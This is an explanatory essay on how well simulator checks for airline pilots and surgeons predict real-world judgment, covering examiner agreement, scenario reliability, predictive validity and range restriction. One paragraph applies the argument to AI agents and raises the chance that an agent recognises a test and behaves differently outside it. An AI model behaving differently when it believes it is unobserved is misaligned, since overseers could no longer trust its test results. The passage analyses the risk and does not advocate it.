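# Simulator certification and how well it predicts professional judgment in real work

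## What a simulator pass is meant to show

Pilots and surgeons take graded tests in simulators before anyone trusts them with passengers or patients. In the sample course in the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, a pilot qualifying as captain on a new type of jet flies a complete simulated trip with a crew on day 25. On day 26, the pilot flies a real aeroplane on the airline's schedule, with an examiner supervising. A surgical resident, a doctor in specialist training, passes a test of stitching and tying knots inside a training box, then returns to the operating room, where a senior surgeon may hand over more of the next operation.

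The pilot and the surgeon have both passed a simulator check, a graded test in a simulator that a professional must pass to gain or keep a licence or a task. The result contributes to certification, the decision that someone may do specified work with specified authority. How well does passing predict what the pilot and the surgeon do afterwards, especially when the work calls for judgment as well as manual skill?

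### The pilot's tests

US airlines can qualify their pilots in two ways. Under the traditional rules in the federal regulations (eCFR), a captain must pass a proficiency check on the aircraft type every 12 months. Every six months, the captain must also pass either another check or an approved simulator course. The check covers a fixed list of procedures and manoeuvres. A pilot who fails one of them can get extra training on the spot and try again.

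Charlie Page (2022), a first officer on the Boeing 787, described how checks of this sort used to run. The pilots showed that they could handle an engine failure on take-off. The simulator then returned them to the start of the runway to show a rejected take-off, and then put them in the air for a landing with an engine out.

The alternative is the Advanced Qualification Program, a voluntary scheme that combines set manoeuvres with a whole flight. In the manoeuvres validation, the pilot performs individual manoeuvres in a simulator. A pilot new to the aircraft may repeat one manoeuvre twice, or two manoeuvres once each, with no coaching in between. In the line operational evaluation, the pilot flies a scenario from take-off to landing with a crew, and the examiner grades each episode. A pilot who crashes or fails more than a quarter of the episodes fails the evaluation. A pilot who fails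 fewer episodes without crashing may get to repeat one or two.

The FAA gives a reason for testing whole flights. Errors of judgment, communication and crew coordination cause most accidents, it says, whereas traditional training concentrates on flying skill and knowledge of the aircraft's systems. Small errors also build on one another over the course of a flight, and they can't do that if the examiner keeps resetting the aeroplane. This is a sensible reason to prefer the simulated flight. It is not yet evidence that the simulated flight picks out the pilots with better judgment. Pilots themselves don't seem to see much difference. The researchers behind *Airline Pilots' Experiences in and Reactions to Their Check Rides*, a nationally representative survey, expected pilots to rate the simulated flight as more useful than the set manoeuvres, and found that pilots rated the two as equally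 effective. (Of course, a pilot's opinion of a test is weak evidence about whether the test sorts pilots correctly.)

The last test is the line check, in which an examiner assesses the pilot on an ordinary scheduled flight. Under the traditional rules, every captain must pass one each year. An airline captain writing in Flying's *Jumpseat* column described his as a routine crossing to London with a friendly colleague as examiner. Emergencies almost never happen on a line check, so examiners rarely get to grade how a pilot handles one in a real aeroplane.

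Under the rules, a simulator pass is not enough to give a pilot full authority, which comes in stages. The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes an examiner's job as ensuring that pilots meet the standard in a particular aircraft before releasing them from training. But a pass in the simulated flight admits the pilot only to supervised flying, which for a new jet captain under the traditional rules normally means 25 hours. After the line check, the captain can command without an examiner aboard, but under tighter limits than colleagues. Until the captain has 100 hours in command of that type, the minimum height for descending without seeing the runway is 100 feet higher, and the visibility required for landing is half a mile greater. A first officer with fewer than 100 hours on the type must leave the landing to the captain in a crosswind above 15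 knots, unless the captain is also an examiner.

### The surgeon's tests

Surgical residents in the United States take a test called Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery, or FLS. In laparoscopic, or keyhole, surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and watches a camera picture. The FLS Program's *FLS Information Bulletin* describes two parts. One is a multiple-choice exam that emphasizes clinical judgment and decisions during an operation. The other scores candidates on speed and accuracy in five box-trainer tasks, none of which is an operation. *FLS Skills Modules/Tasks*, a page from the Toronto hospital network UHN, lists the tasks as moving six plastic objects from one forceps to the other and onto a pegboard, cutting a marked circle out of gauze, securing a loop around a foam appendage, and closing a slit in a rubber drain twice, with a different kind of knot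 each time.

Other simulators come closer to a real operation. In virtual reality, a computer draws the operating field and measures how the surgeon moves the instruments. Physical models imitate an organ or a stretch of tissue that the surgeon can cut and sew. Some tests use the real machine without a patient. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup*, for example, assessed candidates on a working surgical robot.

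It is harder to say what a pass allows a surgeon to do than what it allows a pilot to do. According to the American Board of Surgery's *Booklet of Information* (2025), residents must pass FLS, perform at least 850 operations and be assessed on their performance at work before they can take the board's exams. Gynaecologists must pass FLS or an accepted alternative before their certifying exam, according to ABOG's *Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery* page. The surgery board says that even its full certificate does not determine who may perform which operations. Local bodies decide that, and the American College of Surgeons recommends that institutions consider requiring FLS when making those decisions.

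A pass may also earn a resident a larger part in operations during training. *A Joint Statement from SAGES and the ABS Advocating FLS Certification* (Seymour, Nepomnayshy and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for passing FLS by the end of the second year of residency. But by its own figures, 49 percent of the people who took the test in 2023–24 were in their fourth or fifth year, by which time a resident has usually been taking part in keyhole operations for years. About half the candidates therefore had much of their authority in the operating room before they took the test that should support it.

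### Skill and judgment

Judgment is deciding what the situation is and what should be done. Skill is carrying out the chosen action well.

Page illustrates the difference between skill and judgment with a crew that leaves New York for London in snow and loses an engine shortly after take-off. Keeping the aeroplane straight, climbing away and completing the drills takes skill. The crew must then decide where to go, and turning back to land is not always the safe plan. A crew could handle the failure well and still make a poor decision about where to go.

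Removing a gallbladder takes judgment as well as technical skill, because a surgeon who is good at clipping and cutting ducts can still cut the wrong one. The surgeon has to decide whether the duct in view is the right one, or whether inflammation has made the anatomy so unclear that it is time to stop and change the plan.

The FLS results suggest that manual skill is a poor guide to judgment. *Trends in the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery® (FLS) certification exam* covered 7,232 tests and found a correlation of 0.09 between the written and manual scores, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The most junior residents scored lowest on the written part and highest on the manual part. The comparison isn't clean, because a multiple-choice exam measures book knowledge as well as judgment, but a resident's score on the box trainer still shouldn't be taken as a measure of their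 decision-making.

### From a pass to authority

The testing researcher Michael Kane proposed a way to check claims like these in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). He argued that the evidence a test needs depends on what people want to conclude from its scores. His method is therefore to write down that conclusion and each step leading to it, then examine most closely the steps most likely to fail.

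Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, applied Kane's framework to simulation. It has four inferences:

- Scoring: from what the candidate did to a grade.
- Generalisation: from that grade to how the candidate would do across the whole range of test tasks.
- Extrapolation: from performance in the test to performance in real work.
- Decision: from there to an action, such as granting a licence.

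Any of these can fail while the others hold. An examiner might grade a pilot's response to a simulated engine fire without error and still learn little about how that pilot would handle a fuel leak.

Applied to certification, the argument looks like this:

1. The score records what the candidate did.
2. The score would be similar with other examiners and other scenarios.
3. People who perform better in the simulator perform better in real work.
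4. This holds for judgment as well as for skill.
5. People do at work what they did under test.

Therefore, a pass justifies giving the candidate authority to do the work.

Premise 1 is Kane's scoring inference and premise 2 is generalisation. Premises 3, 4 and 5 all belong to extrapolation, but they are listed separately because one can be true while another is false. Suppose the pilots who do best in the simulator also do best on the line, but only because they are the most skilled at handling the aircraft. Then premise 3 is true and premise 4 is false. Or suppose every pilot at an airline runs the full checklist in front of an examiner but skips half of it on quiet days. The best pilots in the simulator may still be the best on the line, so premise 3 can still be true, but on those days none of them does what the examiner saw.

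People in the field sometimes assert premise 3 with great confidence. Seymour and colleagues write that competence achieved with FLS in a simulator "translates directly to improved clinical performance", though they also warn against treating FLS as an assessment of mastery. The first study on their reference list is a randomised trial in which training on the FLS simulator improved performance in the operating room. That is evidence that the training works, but it doesn't establish premise 3. If practice made every resident better by the same amount, the training would be well worth having, but the test scores might still not distinguish the safer surgeons from the others.

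There tends to be less evidence for the later steps of the argument. The surgical-robot study mentioned above assessed its own test against Kane's four inferences. It found support for scoring and generalisation, partial support for extrapolation, and the least support for the decision. It concluded that the test is fit for giving trainees feedback, but that the evidence does not yet justify using it for accreditation. It would be good to see more test developers assess their own tests this way.

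In *The Role of Licensure Tests*, an article in The Bar Examiner, Kane defined competence as the ability to use knowledge, skill and judgment to solve the problems that come up in practice. But he denied that licensing tests for the professions should claim to predict how well people will practise. Good measures of professional work are scarce, and because only those who pass get to practise, nobody can find out how those who failed would have done. On Kane's view, a licensing test measures some of the abilities that safe practice requires, so a low score is a good reason to keep someone out, but a high score doesn't guarantee safe practice.

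This is a sound defence of failing people, but it is less help to whoever has to act on a pass. An airline that puts a captain in charge of a full aeroplane is relying on the captain to cope, so it needs some positive reason to expect good performance. Premises 3 to 5 are meant to supply that reason.

Even together, the five premises don't establish the conclusion, because they imply that people with higher scores will do better work but not what score is high enough. Kane accepts that any passing mark rests on a judgment about this. A mark set too low would pass candidates who are better than those who failed but still unsafe.

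### Why use simulators at all?

Examiners use simulators despite so many uncertain premises because the most important tests would be unethical to run on the job. An examiner cannot set fire to an engine with passengers aboard or make a patient bleed to test a resident. Nor can examiners wait for such events to happen, because most are too rare. Weersink, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation versus real-world performance*, suggest that simulation may be the only setting in which doctors can demonstrate competence in rare, critical situations. A simulator also lets examiners give every candidate the same case, which no emergency department can arrange.

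The drawback, as Kane points out, is that simulated situations are less representative of real practice, for example in their radio traffic. *Simulator Fidelity Considerations for Training and Evaluation of Today's Airline Pilots* (Longridge, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2001) reported on 29 instructors and examiners from 14 airlines. Nearly all of them played the air traffic controller from a seat behind the crew while also running the simulator and watching the pilots. Only 38 percent simulated any radio calls to or from other aircraft or vehicles. One warned that pilots who trained without realistic radio traffic would have an additional component to cope with in the real world. Simulators have improved since then, but they all leave something out, and designers have to guess which omissions matter.

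Rarity also makes the guess hard to check. A researcher comparing simulated engine fires with real ones needs enough real ones, but the simulator was used because real ones are rare. Premise 3 is therefore easiest to test for routine work, where people need simulators least.

People now make the same argument for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act over many steps instead of only answering questions. A company might give an agent access to its software and ask it to repair a fault, leaving it to choose which files to open and what to change. Developers first test agents in simulated environments, where a mistake can't delete real records, and treat a good result as a reason to let the agent act on real systems. This argument needs the same five premises, with the agent in place of the candidate, but premise 5 must also cover the possibility that an agent recognises a test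 and behaves differently outside it.

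## Whether examiners and scenarios give a stable score

Premises 1 and 2 concern only the test, and both depend on reliability, which is how far a score would stay the same with another examiner, scenario or day. George Mason University's *Scientific Evaluation of Aircrew Performance* illustrates this with a bathroom scale. A scale that gives two very different weights on the same morning is useless. A scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but wrong, so a reliable test can still fail to predict real work. But a very unreliable test can't predict much, because most of each score is luck. The George Mason team gives about 0.7 as a standard for research, where 0 is no reliability and 1 is perfect reliability.

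Researchers know least about whether scores stay stable from one day to the next. As Dismukes explained in *Discussion*, a NASA commentary on simulated flight checks, a crew that repeats a scenario knows what is coming. Researchers could use a new scenario the second time, but they would first have to show that the two scenarios give matching scores, and different scenarios often don't.

### Agreement between examiners

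The usual measure of agreement between examiners is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the candidates, as opposed to disagreement between the examiners. Suppose that three examiners mark the same four pilots out of ten:

| Pilot | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
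| 4 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Examiners A and B differ by one mark on each pilot, which is a variance of 0.5. The pilots' average marks are 4.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 8.5, which have a variance of 3.33. Disagreement between the examiners accounts for 0.25 of that, because averaging two marks halves the variance of 0.5. The remaining 3.08 comes from differences between the pilots. The intraclass correlation is therefore 3.08 / (3.08 + 0.5), or 0.86.

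If C replaces B, ranking the pilots as B does but marking everyone two points lower, the ordinary correlation with A's marks stays at 0.83, but the intraclass correlation falls to 0.45. Some versions of the intraclass correlation ignore a constant difference in strictness, which is fine for ranking people but not for a test with a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 5, A fails pilot 1, C fails pilots 1 and 2, and B fails nobody, even though B's marks agree well with A's.

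Real examiners can be much less consistent. Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues, in *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, showed 28 Delta examiners the same 25-minute video of a crew in a simulator. The crew lost an engine on take-off, abandoned an approach and tried again with little fuel left. The examiners marked whether the crew had performed each of 29 actions, and the average correlation between pairs of examiners' marks was 0.38. In two of the flight's three parts, their overall grades ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

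Goldsmith and colleagues preferred another measure, the share of actions on which an examiner matched the official answer, which averaged 79.6 percent. But the crew had performed 23 of the 29 actions, so an examiner who ticked every box without watching the video would have scored 79.3 percent. The examiners did distinguish between performed and omitted actions, ticking 83 percent of those the crew performed and 32 percent of those it left out. Still, they missed about a third of the omissions, which a check is partly meant to catch. Experienced examiners did no better than new ones.

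The examiners had some excuse, since the grading sheet was new and some of them misunderstood it. But they only had to watch a video, without running the simulator at the same time, which made grading easier.

### Can training fix it?

Under the Advanced Qualification Program, airlines must train examiners in grading and recalibrate them periodically, according to *Gold Standards Training* (American Institutes for Research, 2002). In a typical calibration session, examiners grade the same recording, compare their grades with one another's and with a reference grade, and discuss the differences.

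The George Mason team measured examiner agreement of 0.86 on teamwork and 0.85 on technical performance after training at a regional airline. But this index can also make examiners look better than they are, because it measures how tightly their marks cluster. Examiners who gave every crew a 3 would agree perfectly without distinguishing between crews. In *Evaluation of Aircraft Pilot Team Performance*, which covered 70 pilots, trained examiners reached 0.80 on the same index, but the correlation between their marks averaged only 0.54. Using several measures seems wise, since a single one can hide so much. Holt, Hansberger and Boehm-Davis (2002), in *Improving Rater Calibration and Performance in Aviation*, used five measures of agreement to train one airline's examiners and collected data from two fleets over three years.

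More recent work comes from evidence-based training, a scheme in which examiners grade nine competencies, such as communication and decision-making, usually from 1 to 5. A 1 means not competent, while a 2 is the minimum acceptable grade and may lead to extra training. In *Standardised metrics and methods for instructor concordance assurance*, a report for the European aviation regulator, Ramsdale, Lintott and colleagues (2024) distinguish agreement, where examiners give the same grade, from alignment, where they give the grade set by a panel of experienced examiners. They suggest a target of 95 percent for the basic verdict of competent or not competent.

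In example results from Ramsdale and colleagues, the reference grade for one pilot's communication was 1, but only 50.4 percent of the examiners gave it. Ramsdale and colleagues found it reassuring that 97.3 percent gave either a 1 or a 2, since nearly all the examiners had noticed a problem. But a pilot may fly the line with a 2 and not with a 1, so on communication alone, about half the examiners would have passed a pilot who should have failed. In the report's other data, examiners also differed more over communication than over flying the aeroplane, perhaps because anyone can check a heading or an altitude.

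Dismukes had asked how often examiners recognise an inadequate performance and how often they judge an adequate one inadequate, which matter more to an airline than any correlation. Halldale's *EATS Data* (2025), a trade report on a company's conference presentation, gives similar rates from 2,662 ratings of standard videos. When the reference grades showed that a pilot needed more training, 67.7 percent of examiners saw a need for it, including those who identified the wrong competency. When the pilot needed none, 28.2 percent still saw a need. These figures deserve some caution because needing training is a lower bar than failing, and the company recommends more calibration training. If they held in real checks, about one in three pilots who needed more training would leave without it.

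Examiners can disagree without being careless. In *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, 92 airline pilots of different ranks gave considerably different grades. The researchers then had 18 pilots grade performances in pairs while thinking aloud, and concluded that there were good reasons for the differences. Training that pushes every examiner towards one grade might therefore remove some information along with the noise.

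### What a mark for decision-making measures

Examiners agree more about what a crew did than about its general qualities. In *The Reliability of Instructor Evaluations of Crew Performance* (Brannick, Prince and Salas, 2002), two instructors rated 45 helicopter crews on a simulated mission. The instructors agreed on whether a crew stayed out of icing conditions and on how well it handled the icing problem overall. They agreed much less when they rated qualities such as decision-making across the whole flight. Yet the ratings of those qualities were highly consistent with one another. One plausible explanation is that each instructor formed a general impression of a crew and based the separate ratings on it.

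Employers have met a similar problem in assessment centres, where managers go through several exercises and assessors rate the same qualities in each. According to *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings*, the ratings group by exercise rather than by quality, in two new data sets and three from other researchers. A manager's mark for leadership in a group discussion may therefore depend more on the exercise than on the manager's leadership.

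Brannick, Prince and colleagues (1995), in *The Measurement of Team Process*, found the same difficulty with teams in simulated scenarios. Some of their measures could distinguish student teams from instructor teams, but ratings of the same quality did not agree well across scenarios. They concluded that assessing a particular team accurately takes several observations. *Improving the Construct Validity of Line Operational Simulation (LOS) Ratings* reviewed the evidence on whether ratings of simulated airline flights measure the qualities they name, and found it was still limited to a handful of samples. An airline should be slow to treat a single mark for decision-making as a measure of a pilot's judgment.

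### From one emergency to the next

In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) compared the two sources of error directly. Eighteen practising anaesthetists each managed two simulated emergencies, and two trained raters marked each recording. All 18 treated a patient poisoned by local anaesthetic. Ten also treated malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthesia, and the other eight had to find a hidden haemorrhage.

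The two raters' marks correlated at 0.69 for behaviour, which included decision-making and teamwork, and at 0.57 for medical management. The same doctor's marks in two emergencies correlated at only 0.21 and 0.22. With 18 people these figures are rough, and the true correlation between emergencies could be as high as 0.6. Still, changing the emergency seems to have affected the marks more than changing the examiner did.

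This makes sense if judgment depends on knowing the particular case. Knowing the signs of anaesthetic poisoning doesn't help anyone recognise a haemorrhage. By contrast, a pilot who can keep the aeroplane straight after an engine failure at one airport can probably do it at another.

Adding scenarios helps, because the candidate's general ability counts every time while luck with particular cases tends to cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If one scenario has reliability r, then k comparable scenarios have reliability

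R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one scenario has a reliability of 0.3, four scenarios have a combined reliability of 1.2 / 1.9, or about 0.63, and ten have a combined reliability of 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81.

Real tests give similar figures. Blum, Muret-Wagstaff and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Assessment to Reliably Identify Key Resident Performance Attributes*, put 67 anaesthesia residents through seven scenarios and rated, among other things, whether they formed a clear plan and changed it when conditions changed. The whole test had a reliability of 0.70. Applying the formula in reverse gives about 0.25 for a single scenario, close to the correlations that Sinz and colleagues found.

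The formula assumes that scoring errors in one scenario are independent of those in the others. If the same examiners mark every scenario, an examiner's bias towards a candidate affects the whole test. This helps to explain why Sinz and colleagues estimated that anaesthetists would need more than 20 scenarios to reach 0.7, even with two raters, when the formula alone gives about nine. Assigning a different examiner to each scenario would be a cheap way to reduce this problem.

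The George Mason team reported a consistency of 0.78 for pilots across ten simulator manoeuvres, which works out at about 0.26 for one manoeuvre, much like one anaesthesia scenario. The comparison is crude, since the candidates and the marking were different, but the figures don't quite show that people are more consistent at handling than at judgment. Even if a manoeuvre and an emergency are equally informative, judgment takes much longer to test. A manoeuvre takes minutes, so an examiner can fit ten into a session, while ten emergencies that unfold at a realistic pace could take most of a day.

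### Eight operations in Dublin

*Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* (Toale, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot test at the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland. Thirteen surgical trainees rotated through eight 15-minute stations. At one they removed a gallbladder in virtual reality, and at another they closed an opening in the bowel on a physical model. Two examiners marked independently at only two of the stations, where the intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.77. Consistency across the eight stations was 0.81.

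Toale and colleagues also separated how much scores varied because of the trainees, because of the stations, and because trainees did better at some stations than others. They report a reliability of 0.7 from this analysis and conclude that a pass-or-fail decision would need 14 stations to reach 0.8, the usual standard when the stakes are high. However, their published variances give about 0.83 for eight stations when put into their own formula, so the test may already meet the standard.

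Both figures probably overstate how reliable the test would be in practice. Reliability rises when candidates differ widely, and these trainees ranged from the second year of surgical training to the eighth. People applying for the same certificate tend to be much more alike. Nine of the 13 trainees passed overall, but only one passed all eight stations. The overall mark let a good performance in one operation make up for a poor one in another, although skill in the first would not help a patient having the second.

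### Standard scenarios and predictable ones

Scores are more stable when every candidate gets the same few scenarios, with every prompt scripted. Sinz and colleagues note that shorter, more generic scenarios would help too, though they would be less realistic. But candidates soon learn what to expect when scenarios are reused, and a pilot who knows that the engine will fail is taking a different test from one who doesn't. Dismukes accepted that airlines must write new scenarios fairly often for this reason.

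Examiners can vary scenarios while keeping them equally difficult. They can try out a new scenario on a group comparable to the one that took the old scenario, then revise it or adjust the pass mark if the new group finds it harder. The Irish team chose its operations from a longer list that surgical trainers had agreed on, so later sittings could use different operations.

Expert approval of the scenarios is not enough to make scores stable. Specialists had endorsed all of the anaesthesia scenarios as emergencies that any practising anaesthetist should be able to manage. Yet the eight doctors who did both the poisoning and haemorrhage scenarios averaged 3.2 out of 9 for behaviour in the poisoning scenario and 5.9 in the haemorrhage scenario. If each doctor had done only one of them, the result would have depended heavily on which one it was.

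Scenarios of equal difficulty are not interchangeable. Poisoning and malignant hyperthermia were about equally hard on average, but different doctors did well in each, and this was the largest source of variation in the marks. Equating scenarios for difficulty makes a test fairer to people who sit different versions, but each person still has to face a good number of emergencies before the score gives much indication of how they would handle another.

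## How predictive validity is measured

Premise 3 is about the world outside the test, so a stable score is not enough to establish it. Researchers need each person's simulator score and a later measure, called the criterion, of how well that person did in real work. Predictive validity is how closely the simulator scores are related to the criterion. An airline could study it by recording each new captain's simulator grade and then collecting line check grades over the next two years.

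In *Pilot Selection Methods*, a review for the US Air Force, Carretta and Ree (2000) distinguish two designs. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and measure their work some months later. In a concurrent study, they test people who already have the job and measure their work at about the same time. Concurrent studies are quicker, but they don't show whether scores predict later work, and they leave out people who didn't get the job. In either design, the people who rate the work should ideally not know the test scores, because a supervisor who knows that a pilot did very well in the simulator may rate that pilot's work more highly.

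### Other things people call validity

A simulator can be "validated" without anyone having studied whether it predicts real work. *Advancing Simulation-Based Orthopaedic Surgical Skills Training* (Atesok, Hurwitz et al., 2019) reviews the meanings surgeons give the word. Face validity means that the simulator looks realistic to its users. In one study, participants rated a virtual trainer for keyhole surgery on ten questions and gave it at least three out of five on nine of them. Content validity means that the simulator covers the right parts of the task, and it is also usually judged by users' opinions. These opinions are worth having, but a realistic simulator can still produce useless scores.

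Other studies compare the simulator's score with an expert's. For a spine surgery simulator, the score correlated at 0.86 with a specialist's rating. This supports premise 1, since it suggests that the simulator scores people sensibly, but the specialist wasn't rating later operations on patients.

Training studies do involve patients. Atesok and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which surgical trainees who had practised on a simulator outperformed a control group when they examined patients' knees through a small camera. Like the FLS trial, this is evidence that the training works, but it doesn't establish premise 3.

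People most easily mistake a difference in scores between novices and experts, which surgical researchers often call construct validity, for prediction. On one simulator of joint surgery, senior residents and fully trained surgeons outscored junior residents and medical students. A sound simulator should show this difference. But experts differ from novices in many ways, so even a test unrelated to surgical skill, such as a quiz on hospital abbreviations, would probably separate the two groups.

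Suppose that four students and four qualified surgeons have these scores out of ten:

| Person | Simulator | Real work |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Student 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Student 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Student 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Surgeon 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Surgeon 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Surgeon 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Surgeon 4 | 9 | 8 |

The simulator separates the groups perfectly, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.95 across all eight people. Among the four surgeons, it is zero. The surgeons who scored 7 and 9 in the simulator did equally well at work, while of the two who scored 8, one did worse than them and the other did better. Carretta and Ree illustrate the same pattern and recommend plotting each group separately. The 0.95 correlation does not help a hospital decide which of its qualified surgeons may operate alone, because that decision compares surgeons only with each other.

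### What a correlation of 0.63 means

To calculate a correlation, a researcher measures how far each person's simulator and work scores are above or below the group's average for that measure. These distances are expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread around the average. The researcher then multiplies each person's two distances together, and the average of these products is the correlation. If people who are above average in the simulator tend to be above average at work, and people below average in one tend to be below average in the other, most of the products are positive and so is the correlation. The correlation can range from −1 to 1.

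With a correlation of 0.63, someone who scores one standard deviation above average in the simulator can be expected to score 0.63 standard deviations above average at work. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 72 percent of the people in the top half in the simulator will be in the top half at work. That figure would be 50 percent with a correlation of zero and about 56 percent with a correlation of 0.2.

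The figure of 0.63 comes from Weersink and colleagues, who compared how emergency medicine residents at Queen's University in Canada performed in the simulator and in the emergency department. The residents could sit two simulator exams, in August 2016 and February 2017, each with two emergencies. These included a patient whose heart stopped after internal bleeding and another with a dangerously slow heartbeat caused by too much potassium. Senior doctors gave each performance an entrustment score, a rating of how far the resident could be trusted to work with less supervision. Over the same year, senior doctors used the same form to score residents while the residents treated critically ill patients. Of 28 residents, 17 had scores from both settings.

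Seventeen people is not many. To see how much the correlation could owe to luck, a statistician converts it to a scale on which the errors are roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.63 / 0.37) = 0.741

The standard error on that scale is 1 / √(n − 3), or 1 / √14, which is 0.267. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from 0.218 to 1.265, which converts back to a 95 percent interval for the correlation of about 0.21 to 0.85. The simulator would be only slightly better than a coin toss at picking the top half of residents if the correlation were at the bottom of that interval, and right about 82 percent of the time if it were at the top. Weersink and colleagues report that the result is statistically significant, but that only makes a correlation of zero unlikely. With 100 residents and the same correlation, the interval would have been 0.49 to 0.74. Reviews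 that pool studies of simulation in health care can also narrow the interval if the studies measured similar things.

### Which cases, and which raters?

The interval allows for luck in which residents took part, but not for the several problems with how the study measured their work.

The resident and the senior doctor on shift decided together whether to fill in a form. Weersink and colleagues suspect that residents preferred cases that had gone well, since scores averaged 4.19 in the department and 3.34 in the simulator. If weaker residents were choosier, the workplace scores would have understated the difference between them and stronger residents. The number of scores per resident also varied from one to nine, and two of the 17 residents had only one.

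The cases also differed, as the workplace forms covered seizures, strokes and critically ill children, none of which appeared in the simulator. This mismatch probably lowered the correlation, because anaesthetists who did well in one simulated emergency often did poorly in another, as the previous section described.

Other features of the study probably raised the correlation. The doctors who scored the residents at work knew them, and the simulator examiners may have known them too. Any senior doctor in the department could fill in a workplace form, so the same person might have scored a resident in both places. A resident's strong reputation could have raised both scores, making them agree for reasons unrelated to the simulator. As a check on the examiners, raters who did not know whom they were marking also scored the recordings. A correlation between these blinded marks and the workplace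 scores would be more convincing.

The residents also ranged from the first year of training to the fifth. Fourteen of the 17 were in their third year or later, so this is less of a problem than comparing students with surgeons, but some of the correlation may exist only because senior residents do better on both measures. Researchers can control for experience, though this doesn't always make the correlation smaller. When Carretta and colleagues did so for 171 American fighter pilots, the correlation between ability tests and ratings of the pilots' situational awareness rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

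The study was not strictly predictive, because some of the workplace scores could have come months before the second simulator exam. The residents were also improving all year, and their average score rose from 3.33 in the first exam to 3.98 in the second. The study is modest evidence that doctors who do better in simulated emergencies also do better in real ones around the same time. It does not show whether the simulator would have picked out the better doctors a few years later.

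### Correcting for unreliable scores

Unreliable scores usually make a correlation look weaker than the true relation. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

In the Queen's simulator, agreement between the examiner in the room and the blinded rater ranged from 0.59 to 0.65, depending on the emergency. Weersink and colleagues report no such figure for the workplace. If reliability were 0.6 in both settings, the corrected correlation would be 0.63 / √(0.6 × 0.6), or 1.05, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

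At least one number or assumption in the calculation must be wrong. The figure of 0.6 describes agreement about one simulated emergency, but the study averaged each resident's scores over as many as four. The workplace figure is a guess, and the observed correlation of 0.63 may be too high by chance. The correction also assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated, which is false if a resident's reputation affected both. In that case, the shared error had already raised the correlation, and the correction raises it further.

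Replacing 0.6 with 0.8 in both settings gives a much more believable result, 0.79, but that doesn't justify the assumption. Without a measured reliability for the workplace scores, it is better to report 0.63 and say that the true relation could be stronger or weaker.

Correcting for errors in both the test and the criterion gives the correlation between perfect versions of the two, but a hospital has to make its decisions with the imperfect test. Personnel researchers therefore usually correct only for errors in the criterion when they want to know how useful a test is. The result still depends on the reliability they assume for the criterion. Many reviews have used 0.52 for supervisors' ratings, while *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts the average at 0.65. An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.35 with the first figure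 and 0.31 with the second. The same analysis found 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers, and it recommends that researchers use a figure from the job they are studying.

### The people nobody can follow up

Kane noted that researchers can follow up only the candidates who passed. These candidates' scores tend to be more alike than the whole group's, which lowers the correlation between scores and later job performance. This problem is known as range restriction.

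Carretta and Ree give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Corps admitted 1,036 applicants to pilot training regardless of their scores on five aptitude tests. Among all of them, a composite of the tests had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training. Among the 136 whom the normal standards would have admitted, the correlation was 0.18. For a test of physical coordination, the correlation was 0.40 in the full group and −0.03 in the smaller one. Someone who saw results for only the 136 might well have dropped tests that predicted success in training.

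Employers and licensing bodies can rarely let everyone in, so researchers estimate what they would have found. If selection was on the test itself, the usual formula is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among the people followed up, r′ is the estimate for all test takers, and u is the spread of scores among all test takers divided by the spread among those followed up. With r = 0.2 and u = 2, the estimate is 0.4 / √(1 − 0.04 + 0.16), or about 0.38, which makes a weak test look moderately good.

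However, u = 2 describes a very selective test, one that admits roughly the top quarter of candidates. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues tabulate how much of the original spread remains when a test alone decides who gets in. Taking the top half leaves 60 percent, and taking the top 30 percent leaves 52 percent. If 90 percent of candidates pass, 85 percent of the spread remains, u is about 1.2, and the correction raises a correlation of 0.2 only to 0.23. When most candidates pass a simulator check, range restriction from the check itself therefore explains little of a low correlation.

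The formula also assumes that the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, describes the people who passed and the people who failed. In the wartime example, the normal standards would have admitted about 13 percent of the applicants. If those standards had selected purely on the composite score, u would be about 2.3, and the formula would raise 0.18 to about 0.39, well below the 0.64 that the Air Corps found. Part of the gap may be chance, but Carretta and Ree note that such corrections tend to come out too low. For a licensing test, the assumption is especially hard to check because the test is meant to keep people who fail out of the job. If everyone in the records passed with the same grade, as in some airline records, the grades don't vary and no formula can recover a correlation.

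### The dispute over corrections

Personnel researchers had corrected for range restriction for decades when Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the corrections were often wrong because of where the values of u came from, not because of the formula.

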